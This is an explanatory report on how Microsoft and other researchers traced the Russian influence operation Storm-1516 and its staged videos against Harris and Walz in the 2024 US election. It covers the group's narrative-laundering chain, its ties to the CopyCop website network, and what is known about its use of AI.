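# Microsoft's tracing of the Russian group Storm-1516 and its fabricated videos in the 2024 US election

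## Microsoft's threat analysts and the group they call Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian influence operation, a covert, organised effort to sway opinion in another country. It specialises in videos in which a supposed witness tells an invented, scandalous story, which a chain of websites and social media accounts then spreads as news. The operation began no later than August 2023. In the autumn of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) traced to it several fabricated videos whose accusations against Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, and Tim Walz, her running mate, were all false.

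### The analysts and their five reports

MTAC is a team of dozens of people within Microsoft's security staff. Its mission, according to Microsoft's *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries*, is to detect, assess and disrupt influence threats to the company, its customers and democracies. Clint Watts led the team in 2024, and Microsoft listed his title as general manager in April of that year.

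The election series began on 8 November 2023 with Microsoft's *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023). MTAC took its distinction between election influence and interference from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Influence is any attempt by a foreign government, open or covert, to affect an election, for instance by trying to change voters' preferences. Interference is a narrower category that covers attacks on the technical side of an election, such as voter registration. Everything MTAC later attributed to Storm-1516 falls under influence. MTAC called Russia "the most committed and capable threat" to the coming election, though it had so far seen little Russian effort to sway the primaries. The report did not mention Storm-1516, which had been active for about ten weeks. It warned of videos that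 spoofed real news coverage, but that description better fits another group, Storm-1679.

The second report, Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), published on 17 April, names Storm-1516. MTAC was then tracking at least 70 Russia-affiliated sets of activity that pushed messages about Ukraine, and it identified Storm-1516 as one whose stories had reached American audiences. The third report, Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), published on 9 August, dealt mainly with Iran. It also reported that Storm-1516 had turned to the US election and had become the "most impactful" of the three Russian groups targeting it. Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), published on 17 September, reported that Russian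 groups had begun targeting Harris. The last of the five reports, Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), published on 23 October, added that Russian groups were now using generative AI in their election material, and it attributed a video about Walz to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence.

These documents are five to nine pages each and also cover China and Iran. For Storm-1516, they describe a method and give examples, but they do not include the technical data, if any, that MTAC used to link a given video to the group. Outside readers therefore have to take much of each attribution on trust or look for confirmation elsewhere.

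### A label for a pattern of activity

Storm-1516 is the Microsoft analysts' name for the group, not one the group uses itself. Microsoft names the groups it tracks after weather: Blizzard for Russian state actors, Typhoon for Chinese ones and Flood for influence operations. "Storm" with a four-digit number is a temporary designation for a cluster of activity that is new, unknown, emerging or still developing. The number stays until Microsoft is highly confident of the actor's origin or identity, according to *Microsoft Gives Criminal Hackers New Names Like 'Pistachio Tempest'* in the trade publication CRN.

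Microsoft renamed two other Russian groups in this way while the election series was running. The operation widely known as Doppelganger was Storm-1099 in April and Ruza Flood by August. Rybar, a military blogging outfit, was Storm-1841 in August and Volga Flood in September. Storm-1516 still had its number in the final report. If CRN has the rule right, MTAC was probably not yet highly confident about exactly who ran the operation, although it never hedged in calling it Russian. A slow renaming schedule would also explain the number. Microsoft's public description of the group also changed. In September, the blog post *Russian election interference efforts focus on the Harris-Walz campaign* credited "news reports" with identifying Storm-1516 as a Kremlin-aligned troll farm (an office of paid online propagandists). Five weeks later, Microsoft's *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and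 China step up* (2024) used the same phrase as the company's own description.

The label Storm-1516 refers to a way of working. Microsoft said in August that the group seeds scandalous claims through videos of fake journalists and nonexistent whistleblowers, then amplifies them through inauthentic news sites. Microsoft attributes new videos to the group when they resemble the old ones. In October, it attributed a false story about Harris to Storm-1516, citing the on-camera interview and the pattern of accounts and sites that spread the story. Anyone can film an actor, so a match in video style alone is weaker evidence than the repeated appearance of the same websites, which also occurred here.

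The French government also describes Storm-1516 as something like a tool. The foreign ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) refers to Russian actors "using" Storm-1516 and counts 77 campaigns since 2023. The operation has continued since then. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections*, by DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, covers 45 campaigns against Armenia alone in 2025 and 2026.

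### Clemson's discovery

Microsoft named the operation Storm-1516, but the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina discovered it in the autumn of 2023, according to WBHM's *U.S. intel officials says Russia is behind attempts to smear Tim Walz*. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian 'narrative laundering'* reports that the hub's directors, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, had spent months investigating it.

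In early October 2023, a video circulated in which a woman claimed to have served Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, at a Cartier shop in New York, and held up a receipt for $1.1 million. The story was fabricated. Within days, the Italian news site Open established that the woman lived in Saint Petersburg and had never worked for Cartier. In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) traced the story from a YouTube account with no other uploads, through news sites in West Africa, to DC Weekly, a website that posed as a Washington newspaper. They then searched DC Weekly's featured articles for others that had spread in the same way.

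Linvill and Warren found at least eleven more stories. The earliest of the twelve appeared on DC Weekly on 31 August 2023 and the latest on 8 December, a week before they published. Each began with a supposed witness speaking on a newly active account, surfaced on African or Arabic news sites, and then reached DC Weekly and social media. Most got thousands of shares and tens of thousands of views, and a few got millions of views. Views count how often a platform showed or played something, not how many people believed it.

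When Microsoft reported on Storm-1516 the following April, it described the same sequence and named DC Weekly among the outlets. That overlap is the best evidence that the Clemson campaign and Storm-1516 are the same operation.

### Other Russian groups with similar names and methods

Storm-1679 is the group most easily confused with Storm-1516, because its label is similar and it also makes fake videos about American politicians. Other researchers call it Matryoshka or Operation Overload. Storm-1679 puts the logos of real organisations on its fake clips to make them credible, whereas Storm-1516 invents witnesses. Microsoft found that Storm-1679's election videos imitated Fox News, the technology magazine Wired and the FBI. The group spent months targeting France and the Paris Olympics before it began making videos about Harris in September 2024. It then moved its videos from Russian-language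 Telegram channels to X, where they drew more engagement. One clip, showing a New York billboard that did not exist, passed 100,000 views on X within four hours of its release on Telegram.

Ruza Flood, also known as Doppelganger, copies whole websites. Recorded Future's *Malign Influence Threats Mount Ahead of US 2024 Elections* (2024) documents its clones of Fox News and the Washington Post, along with fifteen sites that posed as original outlets, including "50 States of Lie". Microsoft could attribute this operation much more firmly than Storm-1516. The US government tied the operation to ANO Dialog, a Russian state organisation, and seized its web domains in September 2024. Microsoft suspended more than 20 of ANO Dialog's email accounts. Within days of the seizures, the operators had moved some of their outlets to new addresses.

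Volga Flood, better known as Rybar, operates far more openly. It publishes under its own brand and presents itself as a grassroots military blogger, but Microsoft describes it as a propaganda business whose leaders once worked for Russia's defence ministry or for the media group of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. It also covertly runs channels for American readers. One set of accounts, TEXASvsUSA, called for violence over immigration and posted a 30-second AI-generated video of migrants as zombies at the southern border.

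### Is CopyCop the same thing?

Some press reports use "CopyCop" as a synonym for Storm-1516. Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on online threats, coined the name and has changed its position on whether the two are the same.

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (May 2024) applied the name CopyCop to a network of twelve websites, including the Boston Times and the London Crier. Their operators used large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to rewrite articles from real news organisations with a political slant. By March 2024 they had uploaded more than 19,000 articles, not counting those on DC Weekly. Recorded Future credited Clemson's researchers with first identifying the network. It also noticed that people had written a small share of the articles, which carried specific false stories about specific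 targets. By August Recorded Future counted over 120 sites and wrote that Russia-linked actors had "used" CopyCop to publish such targeted content, which implies that the network was separate from those actors.

A year later, Recorded Future had dropped that separation. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) introduces the network as "CopyCop (also known as Storm-1516)", and *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia*, from the summer of 2026, also equates the two. But the details of the 2025 report still reflect the older distinction. It says the websites publish AI-written articles in bulk and occasionally release a targeted story that somebody else has probably prepared. Of 35 new sites aimed at American readers, 29 had so far published only the bulk articles.

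VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, distinguishes CopyCop from Storm-1516. According to DFRLab's account of its view, CopyCop is a website network that publishes and launders material for several Russian operations, and Storm-1516 is one of its main beneficiaries. This fits the evidence better than treating them as the same operation. Most CopyCop sites have never carried a staged story, and the staged stories also appear in outlets outside the network, such as the Nigerian paper that ran the Cartier story next to its sponsored content. Recorded Future's total of more than 300 new sites in 2025 is therefore not comparable with the French total of 77, because the first counts CopyCop's sites and the second counts Storm-1516's campaigns.

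### From Ukraine to the American election

The twelve stories that Linvill and Warren collected were all aimed at weakening the West's ties with Ukraine. Several falsely accused President Volodymyr Zelensky or his wife of corruption. The group's focus had not changed by mid-April 2024, when Microsoft described its output as anti-Ukraine material for American audiences.

Within about two weeks, Storm-1516 changed subjects. Microsoft found that from late April the group was making fakes about the US election. In one, a supposed whistleblower falsely claimed that the CIA had told a troll farm in Kyiv to disrupt the vote. Another falsely claimed that the FBI was wiretapping Donald Trump's home. In May, the group staged a video in which men dressed as Ukrainian soldiers burned an effigy of Trump.

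Ukraine is still the villain, or the villain's accomplice, in two of those three stories. The group had earlier told Americans that Ukraine was wasting their money, and now it told Trump's supporters that Ukraine was working against their candidate. The shift in late April looks more like the old purpose adapted to an election year than a new one.

President Joe Biden withdrew from the race on 21 July. Microsoft wrote that Russian operations "initially struggled" to adjust, and Storm-1516 did not start producing false stories about Harris and Walz until late August. Storm-1679 and Ruza Flood turned against Harris at around the same time. MTAC had now seen every Russian group converge on the Democratic candidate in the last 90 days of three consecutive presidential elections, and it concluded that the order came from the top of the Kremlin. MTAC may be right, but the timing in 2024 is poor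 evidence for this, because the Democrats had just changed their candidate. Any group already working against their ticket would have had to change targets that summer, with or without instructions.

Storm-1516's first two videos of the new phase came out in late August and early September. One showed supposed Harris supporters attacking someone the video's promoters described as a Trump rally-goer. The other accused Harris of a hit-and-run that never happened, and it spread through the website of a San Francisco news outlet that was only a few days old.

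## How the false Harris hit-and-run story was passed off as news

The San Francisco website made the hit-and-run story appear to come from a respectable source and hid its real origin. Researchers call this narrative laundering, which Clemson University defines as spreading false or misleading information while concealing where it came from. Storm-1516 moves a story through a string of outlets and people until it looks like ordinary news, much as a criminal moves cash through a string of businesses until it looks like ordinary income.

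### The method as Microsoft described it in April 2024

Microsoft first described the sequence that Linvill and Warren had already found. An invented witness appears on a channel created for the purpose, and seemingly unconnected websites in Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere then cover the story. Russian officials, expatriates and sympathisers pass the coverage on. After some days or weeks, Americans repeat the story, "likely unaware of its original source".

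Each step makes the accusation easier to believe or spread. The witness puts a person on camera with a personal reason for speaking out. The websites seem to confirm the story independently, and they give people a link to post instead of an anonymous clip. Ten articles based on one video are still one source, but a reader who finds three of them in a search may not notice that. Officials and expatriates then share the story with their own audiences, sometimes with the added authority of a title. By the time it reaches most Americans, the person vouching for it is someone they already follow, and the original channel is several clicks away.

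### The hit-and-run story, day by day

Someone registered the web address kbsf-tv.com on 20 August 2024. The name imitates an American television call sign, but no such station existed. Czopek and Tuquero (2024), in the PolitiFact fact-check *No proof Kamala Harris injured a person in 2011 car crash*, did not find it in the federal register of broadcasters. Swenson (2024), in the Associated Press story *Microsoft traces fake Kamala Harris hit-and-run video back to Russian troll farm*, reported that the site's operators had filled it with articles plagiarised from real news outlets. At about six in the morning on 2 September, they posted an article and a five-minute video. In the video, a woman in a wheelchair falsely claimed that Harris had run her over in San Francisco in June 2011, when she was 13, and left her paralysed.

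For about a day the story seems not to have spread on X. The earliest post Czopek and Tuquero could find dates from the morning of 3 September. It came from a self-described conspiracy theorist whose paid subscription means X's algorithm promotes her posts. Minutes later a member of the Dilley Meme Team, a group that makes pro-Trump memes, shared the link and then the video, which drew more than 700,000 views. Within the next two hours another paying subscriber posted the video and got 1.8 million views and 11,000 reposts.

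The Daily Dot's *Trump’s meme army helps launders fake claim Kamala Harris paralyzed a child* says the meme team member started the spread. It also mentions speculation that the team was behind the video, because he had put his watermark on it. Czopek and Tuquero's timeline undercuts that idea, since the video had been online for a day when he shared it and somebody else had already posted the link.

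The site was offline by midday on 4 September. CBS News' *Sham U.S. news site spreads false claims about Kamala Harris* reports that posts on X featuring the article and video had more than 7 million views. The story had also reached Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and pro-Russian channels on Telegram. The Daily Dot judged that Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to one another's posts, had already slowed its spread, but if so, they came late.

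### What reporters found and what Microsoft added

Reporters debunked the story within days. CBS News traced the photograph of a damaged car to a 2018 accident in Guam and found the year 2004 printed on a chest X-ray in the video. Czopek and Tuquero found an X-ray of broken ribs in a medical article from October 2010, eight months before the supposed crash, and an X-ray of a pelvis in a 2017 article about children's fractures. San Francisco's police had no record of such an incident. The video and the accompanying article spelled the woman's name differently. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, tested her face and voice, found no sign of AI and concluded that someone had staged the interview.

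Others suspected Russia before Microsoft published its report. The BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh thought the video had the hallmarks of a Russian campaign, according to the Daily Dot. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, told CBS News that the site resembled those in a network of more than 160 sites connected to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Russia.

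On 17 September, fifteen days after the video appeared, Microsoft attributed it to Storm-1516. Six days later, US intelligence officials also blamed Russian actors, according to the Miami Herald. Microsoft's report covers the case in two sentences, which say that an actor played the victim and that the group laundered the video through a website posing as a local San Francisco outlet. The report does not name the site, KBSF-TV, or list the accounts that spread the story. Interaksyon's *Fake Kamala hit-and-run story is the work of Russian propaganda group* (2024) adds that the operation paid the actor, a detail missing from Microsoft's report. Microsoft identified the group responsible, but nearly everything an outsider can check about how the story was built and spread comes from reporters.

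The case fits the April model only loosely. The witness first appeared on KBSF-TV's website, which also reported her claim as news. In the April model, a YouTube channel and several foreign sites had filled those roles. Americans picked up the story in little more than a day, whereas earlier stories had taken days or weeks. Using a local station probably helped. A Nigerian paper would be an odd place to break news of a car crash in San Francisco, and few Americans can name the television stations in a city where they don't live. Clint Watts, the head of Microsoft's team, told Swenson that people take in information from sources they "wouldn't even know to evaluate".

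The French agency VIGINUM attributes kbsf-tv.com with high confidence to the CopyCop network. Some CopyCop sites use the names of defunct local newspapers to look local. VIGINUM counted at least 84 web addresses posing as news outlets that the network registered on 10 May 2024. Having so many sites lets the group choose a plausible publisher for almost any story.

### The rhinoceros story and the trail of evidence

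The false rhinoceros story of 25 September followed the April model much more closely. In a staged interview, a man posing as a park ranger accused Harris of killing an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. Microsoft found the video on a YouTube channel that still had no other uploads four weeks later. A website that the group had used before repeated the story and linked to the video. A correspondent for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, then promoted the story on social media with a link to that website. Anyone who followed the link saw what looked like a sourced news article, and had to click again to reach the otherwise empty channel. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 972* calls the video an AI-enhanced deepfake, but Microsoft describes an impersonator on camera.

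Microsoft called the film itself "clearly scripted and unconvincing", but said the group's strength was its "superficial backlogs of evidence", the supporting material that a curious viewer finds in a quick search. The hit-and-run story had plenty of this. The X-rays were real but belonged to other people. The street corner that the woman named exists, and Czopek and Tuquero confirmed that a cinema was within walking distance of it in 2011, as her story required.

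VIGINUM describes similar deceptions that took more preparation. For a false story in 2023 about toxic waste in Ukraine, the operators invented a French-speaking freelance environmental journalist. His X account, which dated from 2018, began posting about ecology twelve days before the video came out. It then shared the video, thanked a pro-Russian account for passing it on, and kept posting about ecology into December, then stopped. To support false stories about President Zelensky buying property abroad, CopyCop's operators registered websites for a casino hotel in Cyprus and a hotel in the French Alps.

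None of this survives a proper check, but checking takes time. Czopek and Tuquero searched the broadcasting register, police records and news archives, ran reverse image searches and consulted several forensic experts before they published on 5 September. By then the biggest posts were two days old and the website had disappeared. The supporting material only has to hold up for the few seconds between seeing a post and sharing it. However, every borrowed photograph and new web registration also leaves evidence that investigators can find.

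### The rally video, which had no outlet behind it

Storm-1516's video of a staged attack on a supposed Trump rally-goer first appeared on X on 30 August, according to VIGINUM. Microsoft said the video received millions of views and judged that the group wanted to stir up racial and political tension. Swenson reports that X users shared it thousands of times, with comments such as "This is the kind of stuff to start civil wars."

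Microsoft describes no fake news outlet or whistleblower for this video. The video may not have needed either, because viewers who think they are watching a real assault believe they have seen the proof themselves, whereas a witness describing something that happened thirteen years ago needs somebody to vouch for her. The people who shared the video only had to add a caption saying who was attacking whom. The April model therefore describes how the group usually works, but a video could get millions of views without it.

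The missing outlet also leaves outsiders with less evidence. Microsoft could point to a website with a history for the rhinoceros story, but it published no comparable link for the rally video. According to Defense One (2024), Clemson's researchers found that Storm-1516 had hired actors from the West African diaspora to play Black Americans, a habit that could help analysts recognise such a film. Microsoft has not said whether it based its judgment on anything of that sort.

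### VIGINUM's chain

VIGINUM studied 77 operations between August 2023 and 5 March 2025, many more than Microsoft presented. It divides their spread into first publication, laundering, amplification and opportunistic pick-up by outsiders. This model resembles Microsoft's, but VIGINUM uses "laundering" more narrowly. Microsoft applies the word to a story's whole path from Russian source to American reader, while VIGINUM applies it only to the second stage, in which the operators place an article in a foreign outlet that the target audience may find credible. In VIGINUM's terms, KBSF-TV was a place of first publication, and the hit-and-run story may have skipped laundering.

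That would not be unusual, since VIGINUM could confirm a laundering step in only about half of the operations or somewhat more. The way the group first publishes its stories has also changed over time. All of the first 17 operations began on throwaway social media accounts, as did 45 of the 77 overall. From March 2024 the operators increasingly gave their videos to people who already had an audience, which is faster and reaches more viewers at once. From May 2024 they also made more use of CopyCop, whose sites and accounts were where at least 18 operations began. Microsoft published its model in April, while the group was moving away from it.

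If VIGINUM, like Microsoft, identifies the group's work partly by how it spreads, the French agency's count of 77 operations would leave out any that spread differently. The group may therefore spread its stories in more ways than the chain suggests.

VIGINUM also found forms of amplification missing from Microsoft's brief account. Sometimes more than a hundred CopyCop sites carried the same story. Operators also planted links and summaries in the comment sections of at least five American and British outlets, including Fox News and the Daily Mail. NewsGuard traced those comments to at least 194 fake users.

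### Who was paid, who knew and who was fooled

The evidence of payment is strongest for foreign news outlets. At least seven of the articles that VIGINUM examined were labelled with terms such as "sponsored" or "promoted", or appeared in a section for paid content. One outlet, The South African, admitted taking about €620 from an intermediary to run a false story about Germany. Editors who sell space to an intermediary may not know that the customer is Russian. Outlets have regularly deleted such articles after fact-checkers exposed them.

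The one well-documented case of an American influencer being paid involves a fake video of election fraud in Georgia, not the hit-and-run video. In the CNN story *A pro-Trump influencer says a Russian agent paid him $100*, Rosales and Murphy interviewed the first person to post the Georgia video, a Massachusetts man who runs @AlphaFox78, an X account with more than 650,000 followers. He said that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin podcaster living in Russia's consulate in Sydney, had paid him $100 for it, and the same amount about ten other times for memes and videos. A second person confirmed to CNN that Boikov had made multiple payments.

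The payment is easier to establish than his claim that he did not know Boikov worked for Russian state media. He gave CNN cropped screenshots in which he asked whether the video was authentic. Boikov apparently replied that "some big accounts have posted it", although CNN found that @AlphaFox78 posted it first. If the screenshots are genuine, Boikov deceived him, but they also show that he had wondered whether the video was authentic before he took the money and posted it.

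VIGINUM thinks the operators probably paid other accounts too, because those accounts posted in a similar pattern. That is an inference from one confession, and none of the reporting on the hit-and-run story shows that anyone paid the people who spread it. It is unclear how a conspiracy theorist on X found a two-week-old website with no reputation. Somebody may well have sent her the link, but that would not mean she was paid.

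Microsoft describes "coordination" between Storm-1516's production and people who openly work for the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. According to Defense One, Clemson researchers concluded that two Russian organisations, the Foundation to Battle Injustice and the BRICS Journalists Association, maintain a distribution network for the group's videos. VIGINUM observed that a small circle of people with ties to these organisations shared almost every story, often within hours, and judged that somebody had probably asked them to.

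Lawfare shows how such a circle can reach a larger audience. An X account called MyLordBebo, which had routinely shared Storm-1516 stories for a year, posted one of the group's videos and got nearly 100,000 views. Another influential account posted the same video 26 minutes later, and it spread widely. Such regular sharing suggests an arrangement, or at least a strong appetite for these stories, but it does not prove that each person knew a given video was staged. An RT correspondent's link to an obscure website with a record of fabrications is harder to explain as an accident.

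Swenson calls the ordinary Americans who reposted the videos "unwitting". That is a reasonable assumption, since the purpose was to hide the source, but neither Swenson nor Microsoft cites any survey of the people who shared them. People who did not know that a story came from Russia also did not necessarily believe it. In one of the earliest posts of the hit-and-run video, the meme team member asked Harris whether it was true, which let him spread the accusation without vouching for it.

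## The Walz videos and the part AI played

In October 2024 the false stories turned from Harris to Walz, and experts disagreed about how the most widely seen video was made. A staged video is real footage of a person acting out a false story. An AI-altered video is real footage in which software has changed the face, the voice or the words. An AI-generated video contains little or no real footage. The word "deepfake" covers both AI-altered and AI-generated video, which is one reason press accounts of the Walz video are hard to compare.

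### The false accusations of October 2024

Walz once taught at Mankato West High School in Minnesota, and the October stories falsely accused him of sexually abusing students. CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz* (2024) counts at least four separate claims since the start of the month, with millions of views.

WIRED traces the campaign to John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff. On 5 October he appeared on an online show about the QAnon conspiracy theory with an anonymous man who made one of the false accusations and said he had been an exchange student at the school in 2004. An anonymous X account also posted purported screenshots of correspondence with a victim. Axios' *Russia was behind false social posts about Tim Walz* (2024) reports that the screenshots were forged and that the account soon disappeared.

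In the video, which appeared on X on 16 October, a man using the name of a real former student falsely accused Walz of assaulting him. Microsoft's *Russia, Iran, and China continue influence campaigns in final weeks* (2024), the last of its five election reports, gives a figure of nearly 5 million views on X in under 24 hours, not counting the many copies on other platforms. WIRED reports 4.3 million views for a since-deleted post by a prominent QAnon account. The two counts probably overlap.

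Most of Storm-1516's earlier witnesses were invented. Using a real person's identity makes a story more convincing, because anyone who looks up the name finds that he did attend the school, but also easier to disprove, because the real person can respond. Axios reported that the former student told the Washington Post he had never met Walz. For *Russian operatives are targeting Tim Walz*, Klepper (2024) contacted one of the former student's past employers, who confirmed that the man in the video was an impostor.

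The sources differ on when the accusations began to spread widely. Axios credits the forged screenshots, while WIRED says the claims did not go viral until the video came out. If Axios is right, the disinformation campaign had found an audience before it released anything that might have needed AI.

### An actor or software?

Press reports were the most definite about how the video was made. WIRED called it a deepfake, and Axios called it "AI-generated". US intelligence officials were more careful, reporting "several indicators of manipulation" in the material about Walz in a written update quoted by The Washington Times (2024). Klepper noted that some researchers saw possible evidence of AI, but that the officials did not conclude that AI was used. Microsoft also found "signs of manipulation" but added that researchers were still unsure of its type and degree.

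Two weeks after the video appeared, Williams (2024) reported in *Deepfake or cheapfake?* that AI experts agreed the video was fake but disagreed about how it was made. He concluded that it used "either an impersonator or AI technology".

Neither the word "manipulation" nor the former employer's statement shows whether AI was used. The word could refer to anything from a crude edit to a synthetic face, and the statement would fit both an actor who looked a little like the real man and a poor AI copy of his face. However, Microsoft described the rhinoceros video in the same report simply as a staged interview with an impersonator, and mentioned signs of manipulation only for the Walz video, so its analysts seem to have suspected more than acting. AI alteration is a reasonable guess, but the public evidence does not establish it, and it gives even less support to Axios' claim that AI generated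 the video.

### Microsoft's argument that simple fakes do better

The uncertainty matters because Microsoft argued in the same report that AI had so far done little for Russian propaganda. It compared the staged hit-and-run video about Harris, which drew millions of impressions across social media, with an AI-altered clip that Russian-language accounts posted on X and Telegram in mid-September. In the clip, AI-generated audio made it seem that Harris had made a crass remark about the attempts to assassinate Trump. An RT correspondent posted the clip on 23 September, and it drew tens of thousands of views on X. Microsoft attributed it to Russian influence actors but did not name Storm-1516.

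From this contrast Microsoft concluded that "traditional and more rudimentary" techniques had, to date, "much more impact and reach" than AI-altered or AI-generated content.

The conclusion also drew on earlier evidence. In April, Microsoft had reported that fake news stories carrying a real outlet's logo got several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video its analysts had assessed. Clint Watts told a security conference during the campaign that over 14 months his team had logged hundreds of cases of states using AI. According to Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail*, he said all the Russian actors had tried deepfakes and then "moved back to bread and butter, small video manipulations". The shift he described did not last long. By October, Microsoft was reporting that Russian actors had begun to use generative AI in their election material.

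The April report also explained why some AI fakes deceive people better than others:

- Mixing a little AI into real footage works better than generating a whole video. Viewers have fewer oddities to notice, and the fake costs less to make.
- Fake audio is more convincing than fake video. Voices take less data and computing power to imitate, and a listener has no lips or hands to check.
- People are easier to fool in private. On a public platform somebody usually spots the fake and tells the others, but a person on the phone has to judge alone.
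- Frightened people are less careful, especially when news is breaking and nobody yet knows the facts.
- Little-known people are safer to imitate than famous ones. Voters have seen hundreds of videos of a presidential candidate and notice when something is off, but they have no such memory of a local election worker.

These reasons explain the failure of the Harris clip fairly well. Harris's voice was among the most familiar in the country that autumn, and the clip circulated in public. Based on the first two reasons, combining fake audio with real footage should have helped the clip, but it evidently wasn't enough.

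The Walz video, by contrast, was harder to recognize as fake because hardly anyone outside Mankato could have known what the former student looked or sounded like. It too circulated in public, and fact-checkers flagged it as manipulated while it was gaining attention. It still reached nearly 5 million views within a day, so even a crowd that is good at spotting fakes may be too slow to limit their spread.

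### How much two videos can prove

Microsoft compares one of Storm-1516's most successful videos, the hit-and-run story, with a single AI-altered clip of Harris. Most of the group's staged videos drew far fewer views than that. Of the twelve that Linvill and Warren collected in 2023, most drew tens of thousands of views, about the same as the Harris clip. Microsoft's larger log might show how typical staged videos compare with typical AI ones, but the April report gives no view counts from it, so outsiders cannot check.

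The two videos also spread differently. Pro-Trump accounts on X promoted the hit-and-run story, whereas the Harris clip started on Russian-language accounts and an RT employee did the most to promote it. The view counts might have been quite different if the two had swapped distributors. The counts are also hard to compare because one covers impressions on several platforms and the other covers only views on X.

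A claim of "impact" is even harder to support, because view counts do not measure belief. Microsoft cites no survey or experiment on whether either video changed anyone's opinion or vote. The evidence supports only a claim about the reach of those two videos.

The Walz video, which Microsoft discusses on the next page, reached nearly 5 million views in a day. Microsoft could not say whether an actor performed it without AI or somebody used AI to change his face or voice. If AI was used, the video contradicts the report's general claim; otherwise, it is another success for simple methods. Because Microsoft could not rule out AI, it should have stated its conclusion less broadly.

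The narrower claim from April, which holds up better, is that wholly synthetic videos of famous people rarely fool anyone and that small alterations involving obscure people are the greater risk. An AI-altered Walz video would fit this claim well. Watts made much the same point at the conference when he said that altering a video was much easier than generating one and that "small fakes" tended to work better. Both claims are reasons not to worry only about spectacular deepfakes of politicians, but only the broader one implies that AI made little difference.

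### AI in the text of the websites

Comparing video views also misses the AI already in use on the websites that carried the stories. The best evidence comes from DC Weekly, the fake Washington newspaper that prompted Clemson's investigation. *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study in PNAS Nexus by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, including Linvill and Warren, examined what happened when DC Weekly's operators started using a language model.

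The Clemson team downloaded the site's posts after identifying the operation but before exposing it, so the operators had no reason yet to remove evidence. The study covers the 22,889 articles that appeared between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied every story word for word from a few other sites, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with their own. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that other outlets had published the same day. One article from 20 September carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

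Output rose to 2.4 times the earlier daily rate. The site had slowed in the two months before the switch, which would have exaggerated the increase, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline. They acknowledge that something else inside the operation might have changed at the same time, and a before-and-after study of one site cannot rule out that the operators also hired more staff that month.

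The researchers also report a wider range of subjects. They used a topic model, which infers subjects from words that tend to occur together, to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article entirely about one topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article spreads more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose when they repeated the test with other numbers of topics, from 4 to 48.

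This measure is weaker evidence than it appears, because it averages how mixed each article is, whereas the claim is about how varied the whole site is. A newspaper with one article on each of 28 subjects would be very varied and still score zero. The change in sources is more persuasive. Before the switch, the operators copied mainly from the Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and RT, whose articles already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards, they could take stories from Fox News or Russian-language state media and have the model translate them and add the slant.

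Some articles accidentally included fragments of the operators' instructions to the model. Some fragments describe a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, or a framing that favours Republicans. Others contain scores for a story's importance, so the operators probably used AI to choose articles as well as to rewrite them. In a separate test, the researchers found much more about guns and crime in October 2023 than in June. The increase remained after they allowed for coverage of Ukraine and of Israel, which Hamas attacked that October.

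Nobody measured how persuasive the videos were, but Wack and colleagues did test the site's articles. They showed people articles from before and after the switch and found that the AI-assisted ones were just as persuasive and that the site seemed no less credible. The operators had therefore more than doubled their output without an obvious loss of quality, although the AI-assisted articles only had to match journalism the site had copied from others.

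Most of these articles were filler, meant to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper when a staged story appeared among them. AI can therefore help a video that contains no AI, and comparing staged videos with AI-altered ones will not detect that help. Watts seems to have seen this too, as he called producing more text in foreign languages the "most overlooked and valuable" use of language models.

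### A doubtful count of 1,000 AI videos

Storm-1516 produced more in the two years after the election, and reports of its work mention AI more often. NewsGuard attributed 24 false claims about the war in Ukraine to the group in 2025, compared with 15 from RT and Sputnik combined, according to the Odessa Journal's *Storm-1516*. The article also describes deepfake videos and hundreds of AI-driven websites. Bloomberg found more than 190 fabricated stories from the group between August 2023 and the spring of 2026, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*. In the first quarter of 2026, the group produced them at twice the rate of a year earlier. Meduza adds that the group processes its audio and video with AI, which could range from cleaning up sound to fabricating a witness.

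The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* (2026) gives a much larger number, crediting MTAC with recording more than 1,000 AI-made videos for Storm-1516 in the first quarter of 2026. It names no Microsoft publication as the source, and the figure is probably a mistake.

That spring, the deepfake detection company Sensity AI published a similar number, but for videos resembling a set of fake clips of despairing Ukrainian soldiers. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale*, report that the company found more than 1,000 of these videos. They do not mention Storm-1516. Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* reports that Ukrainian officials also cited Sensity AI for "more than 1,000 synthetic videos".

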